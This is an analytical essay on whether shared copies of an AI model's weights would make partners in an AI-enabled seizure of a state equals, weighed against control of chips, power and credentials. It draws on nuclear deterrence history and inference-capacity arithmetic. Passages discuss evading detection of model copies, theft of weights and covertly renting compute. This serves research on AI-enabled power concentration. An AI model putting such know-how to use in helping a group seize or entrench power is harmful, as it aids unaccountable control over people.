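# Copyable Model Weights and Scarce Compute: What Partners in Power Would Fight Over

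## What it means to hold an AI system

A modern AI system consists of two very different kinds of property. The first is the model's weights, a file of numbers that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone who has the file can copy it. The second is compute, which includes thousands of specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that keeps them running. Compute can't be copied like a file. If a small group used an advanced model to take or keep control of a state, and every member had a copy of the model, would the copies make them equals?

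"Having" an AI system covers several kinds of custody, meaning the practical ability to use a thing and to stop others from using it, whoever legally owns it. Suppose partners A, B and C each have the same complete, up-to-date weights file, but A also runs the data center where the model does its work for all three. A could stop B's jobs tomorrow, leaving B with the file and very little to run it on. The three partners have different amounts of each kind of custody, so it would be too simple to say either that all three have the AI or that only A does.

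### Training, inference and instances

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of a model into development and deployment. Development is mostly training: a program passes an enormous body of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well. Later rounds of adjustment take less compute, and some use people's ratings of the model's answers. Development produces the weights file. In deployment, someone runs the finished model on new inputs, which is called inference. Each running session is an instance. A single copy of the weights can serve many instances if there is enough hardware, and the compute required grows with the size of the model and the number of instances.

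Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that a single copy might need only a few dozen chips, at a time when the largest clusters had tens of thousands. Most AI compute still went to running models, because so many people were using them at once. Amazon's cloud business put this share at 90% of its own workload. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) could afterwards run millions of copies of it.

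So when A cuts B off, B keeps the model, but goes from a share of perhaps millions of instances to however many B can run on hardware found elsewhere.

### Five things a partner could hold

It helps to list what A, B and C might each hold, and to ask whether the holder of each item can copy, hide, move or withhold it.

| | Copy | Hide | Move | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, at almost no cost | Easily | Easily | Only until someone else has a full copy |
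| Chips | No | A few, yes; a large cluster, with difficulty | Yes, but they are idle until reinstalled | Yes |
| Building and power supply | No | With difficulty | No | Yes |
| Credentials that allocate jobs | Yes, but the operator can cancel them | Easily | Easily | Yes |
| Staff and methods | Methods, yes; people, no | Methods, for a while | Yes | People can refuse to work; methods tend to leak |

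A can ration access to the weights only while it alone has the file, and it permanently loses that ability once B has a complete copy. B cannot credibly give the file back, because it has no good way to show that no other copy exists. This is why *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a design in which no participant ever has the whole file. Sastry and colleagues add that a single copy runs on so little hardware that an outsider would struggle to find where it was running.

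Chips are the opposite of weights. A chip has finite throughput, so time spent on C's job is time B does not get. Whoever physically has the chip can also generally keep others off it, most simply by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, as Sastry and colleagues point out in a footnote. They were writing with regulators in mind, but the point matters more for A, B and C. An intruder may get onto A's machines for a time, but A can remove the intruder after noticing, whereas nobody can cut off a person who has taken a copy of the weights.

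The partner who has the chips may not control the building or its power supply. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 chips Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. A facility for such machines can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need a long permitting process. Someone might put one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Most AI developers rent their chips from a few cloud companies, which in turn need power, so the description "A runs the data center" can leave out a second set of partners.

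Credentials are the accounts and keys that control whose jobs run. They are data, so B can copy them, but the copy works only while the operator's system accepts it. Day-to-day exclusion mostly happens at this level, through network access controls rather than by unplugging machines. A partner who owns the building but has no administrative rights may therefore have less custody than the engineer who has them.

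Staff and methods matter because a weights file does not produce its successor. Methods spread fairly freely once they are public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, writes that rivals now replicate AI advances within months or even weeks. People are harder to acquire, and they can refuse to do the work. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military contract, after employees protested. Compute matters here too, because researchers with more chips can test more ideas. If A keeps the research team as well as the data center, B's and C's copies will slowly go out of date unless A keeps sharing new ones.

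### Rival goods and excludable goods

Two terms from economics describe most of what the table contains. A good is rival if one party's use takes it away from another, as with a sandwich, a parking space or an hour on a chip. It is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. A good can have one property without the other. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep boats away from them. A pay-television signal is excludable, but one more viewer takes nothing from the rest.

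Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, examines five layers of AI in these terms. He finds compute the most clearly rival layer, calls the energy beneath it unambiguously rival, and treats weights as non-rival once their developer has released them. For the partners, this means that B can use the file without limiting C's use of it, but every hour B uses the data center leaves less computing capacity for C.

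The weights are non-rival in use, but being the only one who has them is an advantage that copying destroys. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting models from theft, explains that a competitor who gets hold of a company's trained model can sell its services at negligible marginal cost, so the company loses its edge even though its own file works as well as before. In politics, the corresponding advantage is called exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use a capability that others lack. Tom Davidson and co-authors have argued that it could help a small group seize power. When A gives B and C the weights, the model loses none of its capability, but A no longer has exclusive access relative to B and C. The three of them still have it relative to everyone else, at least until one of them passes the file on.

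### The origin of the argument about compute

The best-known statement of the contrast between copyable models and scarce hardware is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on how governments could regulate AI. They argue, for four reasons, that compute is the easiest input to control. They credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to see the importance of compute for governing AI.

Compute is *detectable*, because large clusters take up so much space and power. It is *excludable*, because chips are physical objects that one party can keep from another. It is *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. Sastry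 and colleagues score compute high on all four properties. They score a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high only on concentration, since few organizations make frontier models.

Each property also applies to A, B and C, with some changes. Because compute is quantifiable, the partners can talk about compute shares, the fraction of the group's usable total that each controls, and notice when a share shrinks. Because supply is concentrated, a partner who loses a share cannot simply buy another. Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. Excludability fits the partners least well. A regulator can rely on courts and police to exclude somebody, but partners who have just taken over a state may have no such third party. Compute is then excludable only in the sense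 that whoever has people at the site can exclude the rest. The paper does not discuss that case, though it warns that central control over compute could itself concentrate power.

Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument weakens over time, because they expect technical progress to erode many of the controls they describe. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, and each dollar buys more operations. Training may also spread across several sites, where it is harder to detect. Some capabilities never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4.

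They reply that it depends on whether absolute or relative capability matters. A fixed level of capability gets cheaper, but the frontier keeps moving, and the few who can afford it stay ahead. What little hardware B can get will do more with the same file every year, but so will A's hardware.

### Copying as a restraint on betrayal

On one view, which can be called the parity position, having copies of the weights deters partners from betraying each other. Most of what was spent on the enterprise went into producing the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls them the end product of the entire investment and holds that a rival who stole them could wipe out years of technological advantage. Proponents reason that a copy shared voluntarily gives a partner the same power. If partner A expels partner B from the data center, B still has the model and now has a grievance against A. A therefore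 has less to gain from betrayal than it seems, and more to fear, and does not betray B because it foresees this. People who argue this way often have in mind the restraint that nuclear weapons are said to place on states that both possess them.

Versions of the idea appear in public debate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers arrangements in which one state irrevocably shares a model with others to preserve a balance of power. In the August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, applies the idea to society at large. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now.

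However, the supporters do not claim that equal models are enough. The paper on hardware guarantees concedes that destabilizing shifts could still occur even if general AI capability were fully equal. Zuckerberg's essay goes further, because its account of public safety depends on defenders having more compute, which they will use to "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". He had made the same argument two years earlier, when TIME reported his claim that institutions with more compute could check bad actors with less, so long as everyone had similar models. That may well be reassuring when the institutions are a police force and a health service, but from B's perspective, the institution with more compute is A, which could use it to check B.

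### Copying as a shift in what the partners fight over

The opposing view, the infrastructure position, draws a different conclusion from the same fact. If A, B and C all have the weights, none of them can offer the weights to the others or threaten to withhold them. They can still bargain over what remains scarce: chips, electricity and the right to allocate them. On this view, the partners remain rivals after the weights are copied, but they compete over the data center, where A already is.

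Ord's report states the premise most carefully. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a model use more compute on each task, and to the extent that they do, "it matters less who has the model weights and more who obtains inference compute". In his hypothetical example, if the compute per task rises a hundredfold, the same chips run a hundredth as many copies, and a thief who has avoided the cost of training must still pay the full cost of running the model, which is larger at scale. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries. It treats each running copy of a model as a virtual employee and concludes that a country with ten times the compute can field proportionally more of them, even when its rival's models are nearly as good.

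Ord says only that the value of securing weights falls "somewhat". His argument concerns the compute that users need to run the model. Developers can also use inference compute during training, to generate better training data, and Ord finds the consequences of that much less clear. It would seem to favor B, since the compute A used in training has already improved the weights that B copies.

Ten times the compute may not be ten times as valuable. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to compute diminish for both training and inference, though it allows that inference compute may turn out to be different in kind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. This is weaker evidence about the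 partners, because it concerns who can build a good model, and B already has one. Zuckerberg raises the possibility that a system that improved its own efficiency might get a hundred times more out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else with a small share of the world's compute. If so, counting chips could badly mislead the partners about who was strongest, although A, with the most chips to experiment on, might also be the most likely to find such a gain.

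How useful a copy of the model is to B depends largely on what B would need it for. Ord notes that someone who wants high performance on a small number of tasks does not need to run a model at scale, and can use a lot of compute on each task. If A's restraint depends on B being able to do a few very difficult things after a break with A, a copy and modest hardware might be enough. If it depends on B keeping pace with A month after month in research, administration or surveillance, B also needs something close to A's compute.

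## What nuclear history says about shared possession

The nuclear case for parity rests on Kenneth Waltz's argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a state with a handful of bombs can deter a state with thousands. If he was right, and a copy of the weights resembles a bomb, then partner B can deter partner A even though A has far more chips.

### How a small arsenal deters a large one

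Waltz, an American political scientist, distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. A state can defend itself, which makes an attack hard to carry out, or it can deter the attacker by threatening a punishment that outweighs any gain. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to beat an enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy those cities even if it loses every battle. An attacker therefore has to consider how many warheads would get through, and hardly any gain is worth losing even one or two cities.

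China was the hard case for Waltz. A 1979 study cast doubt on whether China could deter the Soviet Union, since it had perhaps 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and the Soviets had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that finding virtually all of them would not reassure anyone in Moscow. The Americans had faced the same problem in Cuba in 1962, when their air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles there but would not guarantee the rest. Because warheads are fairly small and easy to move, Waltz thought a new nuclear state could keep its enemies uncertain with ten real weapons and ten dummies.

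If neither side can disarm the other, extra warheads add very little. When Waltz wrote, the United States had about ten thousand warheads and the Soviet Union about six thousand, and he thought the difference made the Americans no safer. He limited this claim to weapons meant for punishment. Forces meant to fight other forces "have to be compared", he wrote, because the stronger one may win.

### Sagan's reply

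Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, answered Waltz in a 1994 article, later revised as a chapter of their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He objected that Waltz had worked out what a sensible state ought to do with its weapons and then treated this as a prediction. Sagan did not claim that the leaders of new nuclear states would be irrational. But in practice, military organizations look after the weapons, and they have budgets to protect and routines that they rarely change.

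Sagan examined how well real militaries had met three requirements for stable deterrence. The first state to arm must not attack its rival while the rival is still arming. Both must build forces that can survive a surprise attack. Neither side's weapons can be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

In mid-1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a report that, according to a memorandum of the time, favored deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Eisenhower refused, partly because he could not see what anyone would do with a victory in such a war.

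Survivable forces also took longer to develop than Waltz's theory suggests. The leaders of the US Navy resisted the missile submarine, which became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no dependable retaliatory force until the early 1980s. Soviet crews built the same triple fences and wide-curved access roads around each supposedly secret missile silo, so American photo analysts knew where to look. An accident also caused a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 28, 1962, a radar operator ran a test tape, and the American air defense command received a report that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida.

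None of these episodes ended in nuclear war, which is a fair point in Waltz's favor. But they suggest that keeping a force hidden and well controlled takes a lot of effort, often under pressure from outside the military. B would face a similar problem. The file is easy to hide, but the people running it would need machines, electricity and suppliers, and would probably fall into habits that A could learn to spot.

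The danger of an early attack also applies to shared weights. If B has a copy but no hardware yet, B is like a state that has begun a weapons program but has no bomb. Waltz conceded that an attack looks most promising at this stage, because the victim cannot hit back. He doubted that it would achieve much, since the victim could start again and the attacker would have to keep striking or occupy the country. He cited Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981, which in his view only made Arab states more determined. Likewise, if A destroyed B's chips, B would still have the file. But if A controls the police, watching one former partner indefinitely is much easier than occupying a country.

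### Four conditions for possession to equalize

Waltz's argument and Sagan's objections to it suggest that a weapon makes a weak holder the equal of a strong one only if four things are true:

- **Independent use:** the holder can use the weapon without anyone else's permission or help.
- **Sufficiency:** a few weapons can do more harm than an attacker could hope to gain.
- **Survival:** some of them would still be usable after a surprise attack.
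- **No cancellation:** the rival's larger stock cannot block or undo what the small one does.

Copied weights do best on survival. B can cheaply keep the file in several places, and A could never be confident of having found every copy. In this respect a file is better than a warhead. B does not even need Waltz's dummies, because real copies are just as cheap. But B must also protect the machines it plans to run the model on. If A finds and seizes them, B still has the model but cannot use it.

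This also makes independent use doubtful. B can run an ordinary copy without A's approval, but not without hardware. A warhead stores its destructive energy and can release it all at once after years in a bunker, whereas a model works only while somebody supplies chips and power. If B has only ever run the model in A's data center, B needs A's help to use it, which makes it a poor deterrent against A. B would need some hardware outside A's control beforehand, and how much depends on what a copy can do on a few machines.

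Sufficiency is harder to judge, because nobody knows what B's copy could do to A. Waltz thought nuclear deterrence worked partly because the consequences were easy to predict. Leaders did not need a close estimate of the enemy's forces to know that a war could destroy their largest cities. He also thought a small chance of total ruin was enough to make them careful. The parity position is therefore most plausible if A believes there is some small chance that B's copy could do something catastrophic. If the worst A expects is a weaker competitor, A is in the same position as states before nuclear weapons, which often went to war because they expected to be able to bear the losses.

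A's larger stock of compute could also cancel much of what B does. Waltz borrowed a contrast between missiles and battleships from Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy. Britain's Dreadnought, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete because battleships fight each other. Missiles don't fight each other, so a better missile on one side does not make the other side's useless. Most of what B might do with a model looks more like naval warfare. If B used it to attack A's computer networks, sway public opinion or develop new technology, A could put many more instances of the same model to work on the opposite task. Zuckerberg's case for public safety depends on this advantage.

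B could threaten to publish the weights, which A's chips could not block as easily as other threats. Publishing takes almost no compute, and A could not reverse it once other people had the file. Both partners would lose their exclusive access, much as both sides would suffer in a nuclear exchange. How much this would hurt A depends on who else has enough hardware to use the model. If nobody outside the group comes close to A's compute, A might accept the loss.

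Waltz also thought deterrence protected only what was clearly the holder's own. An Israeli nuclear threat would not protect occupied land, he argued, because nobody would believe that Israel would risk destruction to keep it. This limit matters a lot for A, B and C because, having just seized a state, they would have few settled claims. A could take a ministry one month and a share of the data center the next, and B would have to decide each time whether stopping A was worth a ruinous fight.

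Waltz also did not expect nuclear weapons to be much use in a struggle for power inside one country. "Who would they aim at?" he asked, and suggested that soldiers with political ambitions would rather command troops. A model that can monitor officials or run an administration would be much more practical in such a struggle. So B's copy may be more useful to B than a bomb would be, while doing less to restrain A.

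### Divided custody of nuclear weapons

Governments have often separated having a nuclear weapon from being able to use it, though comparisons with nuclear weapons usually assume the two go together. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer held one key and an American officer held the other. A launch required both keys, so either government could veto it.

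Permissive action links do a similar job. They are locks built into a weapon that prevent it from arming without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. An ally's soldiers could then guard a bomb for years without having any authority over its use. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, argued that only a national government could be trusted with the decision to use nuclear weapons, a view Waltz shared, and France built its own.

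Dual keys create a kind of equality by giving each partner a veto. If A, B and C all had to approve every large job in the data center, any one of them could stop the other two, and none could act alone. Copying the weights also puts the partners on an equal footing, but it lets each of them act independently as far as their hardware allows, and none can stop the others from running the model elsewhere. A group that wants to prevent betrayal might prefer the vetoes, provided that the partner in the data center cannot ignore them.

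#### The Soviet briefcases, August 1991

A 1991 coup in Moscow showed that a credential is of little use without the system it gives access to. The Soviet president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase that connected them to the nuclear command network. On August 18, the plotters cut communications to the Crimean villa where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday, which disconnected his briefcase. One of the plotters was the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, who had his own briefcase.

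Gorbachev's briefcase had already been cut off from communications when the officers in charge of it took it back to Moscow on August 19, two days before the coup collapsed. The lawful head of state could no longer use it, but it is less clear whether the plotters could have authorized a launch without him. B's login to a shared data center would fail in the same way if A cut the connection. Unlike the briefcase, B's copy of the weights would still work, since it can run on any suitable machine without a network's authorization.

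#### Ukraine, 1991–94

When the Soviet Union broke up that December, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles, and 2,883 tactical weapons. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives lower figures of about 600 cruise missiles and 2,600 tactical weapons, and warns that estimates of the cruise missiles vary widely. By either count, Ukraine had many times the number of weapons Waltz thought a small state needed.

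Ukraine could not launch the nuclear weapons on its territory. That authority lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and with Marshal Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth of Independent States. *Despite the Threat it Faces, Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons*, from the German Marshall Fund, explains that permissive action links meant the weapons could be triggered only from Moscow.

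Formally, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were to decide together on any use of the nuclear weapons, through a special telephone link to Shaposhnikov. Sinovets and Budjeryn report an allegation that Yeltsin then issued a secret decree letting him order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. Their evidence is a remark by Kazakhstan's president to the French foreign minister in January 1992, so it is not certain that the decree existed. Still, an agreement to decide jointly, though easy to make, is hard to rely on when one party operates the system.

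Ukraine might eventually have been able to take control of the nuclear weapons on its soil. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, judges that the country lacked key parts of a weapons program but had the scientific and technical capacity to develop them fairly quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) puts the time at 12 to 18 months, though it cites only unnamed Western analysts. Ukraine also had a factory in Dnipropetrovsk that built long-range missiles. So a lock may only delay someone who physically holds the weapon, and Moscow would have had the most reason to intervene during those months.

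Ukraine's leaders never seriously tried to turn the arsenal into a deterrent. Sinovets and Budjeryn searched Ukrainian and American archives for signs of such thinking and found very little. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who drafted Ukraine's non-nuclear pledge of July 1990, reasoned that any nuclear force would remain tied to Russia's technology and control systems, so keeping the weapons would make Ukraine less independent. This counts against the parity position, which needs both A and B to see B's copy as a deterrent. Waltz expected nuclear states to reach that view more or less automatically, but Ukraine did not, even with more than a thousand warheads.

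Ukraine could not fire its nuclear weapons, but they still had value in negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* records that Ukraine at one point offered to dismantle only 36% of its missiles and bombers and 42% of its warheads, and that the United States offered more financial help if it ratified an arms reduction treaty. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Although Ukraine could have kept the weapons, it had sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996. It had no means of enforcing the assurances, which did not prevent Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014.

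Ukraine had the silos, the troops and the territory, but Moscow held the authority to launch. Ukraine was closer to a partner who owns the data center but has no administrative rights than to B, who can use its copy of the weights without anyone's authorization but has nowhere to run it. The case therefore also raises some doubt about the infrastructure position, because holding the site was not enough to control the weapons.

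#### Incirlik, July 2016

The Americans controlled the nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey but relied on the Turkish government for electricity. Outside analysts estimated that about 50 bombs were there in July 2016, when part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. The government cut the base's outside power on July 16 and soon arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of supporting the plot. The base ran on its own generators for about a week.

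The Americans kept custody throughout, and losing outside power did not let Turkey use the bombs. A stored bomb needs very little electricity because it sits idle, while a data center needs tens of megawatts or more continuously. It stops producing anything useful soon after its backup supply runs out. Whoever controls the power line to A's site would therefore have a much stronger hold over A than Turkey had over the Americans. If B controls it, A's position is weaker than its number of chips suggests.

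### Weights as a bomb design, compute as fissile material

Supporters of the infrastructure position can also draw on nuclear history by comparing the weights to a bomb's design rather than to the bomb. The US government tested how much of a barrier the design was in the Nth Country Experiment, which is described in documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a collector of declassified government records. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined in 1965. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, to avoid giving hints through facial expressions.

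They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who had helped oversee the project, told them the device would have worked. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon without access to secrets.

In the project's cost estimate, the major expense was producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. The plants would cost around $60 million, and running them would take $10 million a year and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

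Much of nonproliferation policy focuses on nuclear material because governments cannot recall the knowledge of how to build a weapon. When the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US Congress set aside $400 million a year to help secure and dismantle its weapons. The United States also bought roughly 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from Russia for about $17 billion, as Budjeryn recounts. That program ran until 2013 and turned the uranium into fuel for civilian power plants. Washington expected the republics that gave up their weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material and to control exports. The case that Sastry and colleagues made in 2024 for governing AI through compute has the same structure, since a government that cannot recall the knowledge can at least keep track of the physical input.

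Governments never stopped guarding the knowledge, though. American reviewers still black out most of the experiment's reports, and officials in 1991 worried about Soviet weapons scientists finding work abroad. Frank doubted that stolen blueprints would be enough, because people learn much of weapons work by doing it with others. The experiment's three physicists were also in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and he did not think that just any three physicists could have succeeded.

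Comparing model weights to a bomb design understates what B gains from a copy. A team with a design still has to understand it and build the bomb, whereas the weights are a finished product that B needs only enough skill to run. B would not have to learn how A's researchers produced them.

The nuclear comparison also overstates how completely A could keep B away from compute. Almost nobody has an ordinary reason to own weapons-grade uranium, so an inspector who finds an unexplained quantity of it has good grounds for alarm. But businesses and universities around the world buy AI chips or rent time on them, and B could do the same under an unremarkable company name. Chips are also easier to repurpose. A machine that runs a shopping website in the morning could be running B's copy that night, whereas enriched uranium that has been blended down into reactor fuel can't be turned back into weapons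 material without an enrichment plant.

Chips also differ from fissile material in how quantity matters. A state needs a minimum amount of fissile material to build a bomb, so an adversary can prevent it from becoming a nuclear power by keeping it below that amount. B can run some instances with only a few chips, and more as it gets more chips. A might manage to limit how many instances B runs, but would find it very hard to stop B from running any. A state with enough material for several bombs may have all the deterrent it needs, while B would have to keep acquiring newer chips just to hold its share against A.

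I would not put the uranium comparison much higher than the bomb comparison as a guide to what partners would do.

### Reasoning from a few cases

Waltz held that the past is a guide to the future only to the extent that people face a similar situation. By that standard, most of the nuclear record is fairly distant from A, B and C, because it concerns states with their own territory, armies and populations. Few partners in a seized government would have anything comparable. The United States also pressed Ukraine to disarm and offered to pay, whereas there might be no outside power that all three partners would listen to.

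The record is also short. In 1981 Waltz could draw on 35 years of history and seven countries, including India and Israel. A 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear policy, called his debate with Sagan an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Budjeryn warns against treating even Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as one case, since their governments gave up the weapons for different reasons.

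Even a few cases can refute the general claim that possession alone makes partners equal. Ukraine had 1,240 strategic warheads in its missile silos and was not Russia's equal. But B could not learn from any number of Cold War cases how likely A is to turn on a partner who has a copy of the model, because that depends much more on what the copy could do with whatever hardware B managed to keep.

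## What a copy of the weights can do on a given amount of hardware

Suppose that partners A and B have split and both have the same weights file. B still has one server with eight AI chips. A has a site with 220,000 chips, about the size of one that an AI company has leased. B can work on a single hard question about as well as A can. But for work that needs a great many instances at once, B can do only about 1/27,500 as much, because A has 27,500 times as many chips.

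On October 29, 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download. The model is useful for putting numbers on this because its size is public, which is rarely true of the leading closed models. It is not the best model of its day, or even the best open-weight one.

### The file and the memory it needs

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each parameter to 4 bits halves the file size but loses some precision. The files people download are larger than these figures, probably because compressed formats also store scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The published sizes in the last column come from Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

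| Bits per parameter | Size by arithmetic | Published file |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,050 GB | not given |
| 4 | 525 GB | about 610 GB |
| 2 | 263 GB | 302–378 GB |
| 1 | 131 GB | 233 GB |

To run the model at a useful speed, B has to fit the whole file into the chips' own fast memory. Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips for the 4-bit version, so eight would be plenty. Older chips would leave less room. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), from a group that develops software for running models, compares the H800 (80 GB of memory) with the H20 (96 GB). Eight H800s have 640 GB in total, so the 4-bit file would leave 30 GB for everything else, including the working memory each instance needs for the text it is handling. Eight H20s would leave about 160 GB.

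The 1-bit and 2-bit files fit on a desktop computer, an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much ability they lose. Mistral reported that even the 4-bit version of its previous large model did worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens, and recommended the 8-bit version for those. So B could run a copy on a desktop computer, but wouldn't know how much worse it was than the one in A's data center.

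### From tokens to instances

A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Mistral Large 4 uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 specialized subnetworks, called experts, and uses four of them plus one shared expert at each step. That makes 52 billion active parameters, or about 104 billion operations per token. B still needs memory for all 1.05 trillion parameters, because the next token may need different experts.

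Measured speeds are a better basis for the estimate than advertised chip speeds, because chips generating text spend most of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. An H800 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 104 billion operations per token, eight of them could in principle process 152,000 tokens per second, but real servers write text much more slowly.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures for a full day of serving its model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that in 24 hours the system read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, an H800 server handled 73,700 tokens per second when reading and 14,800 when writing. At those speeds, the day's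 work would occupy about 95 servers reading and 131 writing around the clock. Averaged across the total of about 227 servers, output was about 8,600 tokens per second per server.

Mistral Large 4 has more active parameters, so scale that down by 37/52, to about 6,100 tokens per second. If each instance writes 20 tokens per second, B's server can run about 300 instances. A's site can run about 8 million. The estimate assumes that:

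- speed falls in proportion to active parameters;
- the partners' instances read and write in the same proportions as DeepSeek's customers did, and reuse earlier text as often (56% of DeepSeek's input was already in storage);
- every instance writes continuously, and every server is full;
- both partners have the same chips, as fast as DeepSeek's but with enough memory for the file;
- a server on its own is as efficient as one in a large cluster.

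The number of instances B could run depends heavily on the chips. LMSYS measured 5,700 generated tokens per second on a server of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 on a server of H100s. Substituting these speeds for DeepSeek's own would give B 120 instances on H20s or 460 on H100s. The H20 has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but generated text at 39% of DeepSeek's rate, although the workloads were not identical. Chips that would be poor for training can therefore be adequate for running a copy.

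The last assumption is too favorable to B. A chip works most efficiently when it loads part of the model from memory once and uses it for many customers' tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens need different parts, so the operator needs many more simultaneous users to reach the same efficiency. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that a large model of this kind has to run on more than one server to be efficient. DeepSeek and LMSYS both run such models across many servers. A can do the same with its 27,500 servers, but B can't.

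A may also have newer chips. In a test that simulates live users, NVIDIA reports 2,907 tokens per second per chip for its Blackwell Ultra generation and 556 for the older Hopper generation. The organization that runs the test had not verified the Hopper figure. Counting chips without considering their age could understate A's advantage by a factor of five.

B can also choose between many slow instances and a few fast ones. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe this as a trade-off between a system's total output and the speed each user sees. B could run a few dozen instances considerably faster than 20 tokens per second, but total output would be lower.

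### What more compute buys

A can set many of its eight million instances to the same problem and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, B has a 95% chance of success with 300 attempts. For one it solves once in a million tries, B's chance is 0.03%, while A, with 8 million attempts, is almost certain to succeed.

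This arithmetic overstates A's advantage, because attempts by the same model aren't independent. If the model lacks some idea, all 8 million instances may lack it. A must also be able to recognize a correct answer. That is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested, but much harder when it is a plan to keep a ministry loyal, so A might gain no more from eight million such plans than from ten. B can also make up for having less hardware by running it longer, though its server would need a little over three years to match what A's site does in an hour.

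B is close to A's equal on a single question that requires long reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each token depends on those before it. At 20 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes about 14 hours, whether the server belongs to A or B. A can speed up each instance somewhat by giving it more hardware, but it cannot split one chain of thought among 27,500 servers. A's advantage returns when there are many questions. If each task takes a hundred times the compute, as in Ord's example, B can work on three tasks at once and A on about 80,000.

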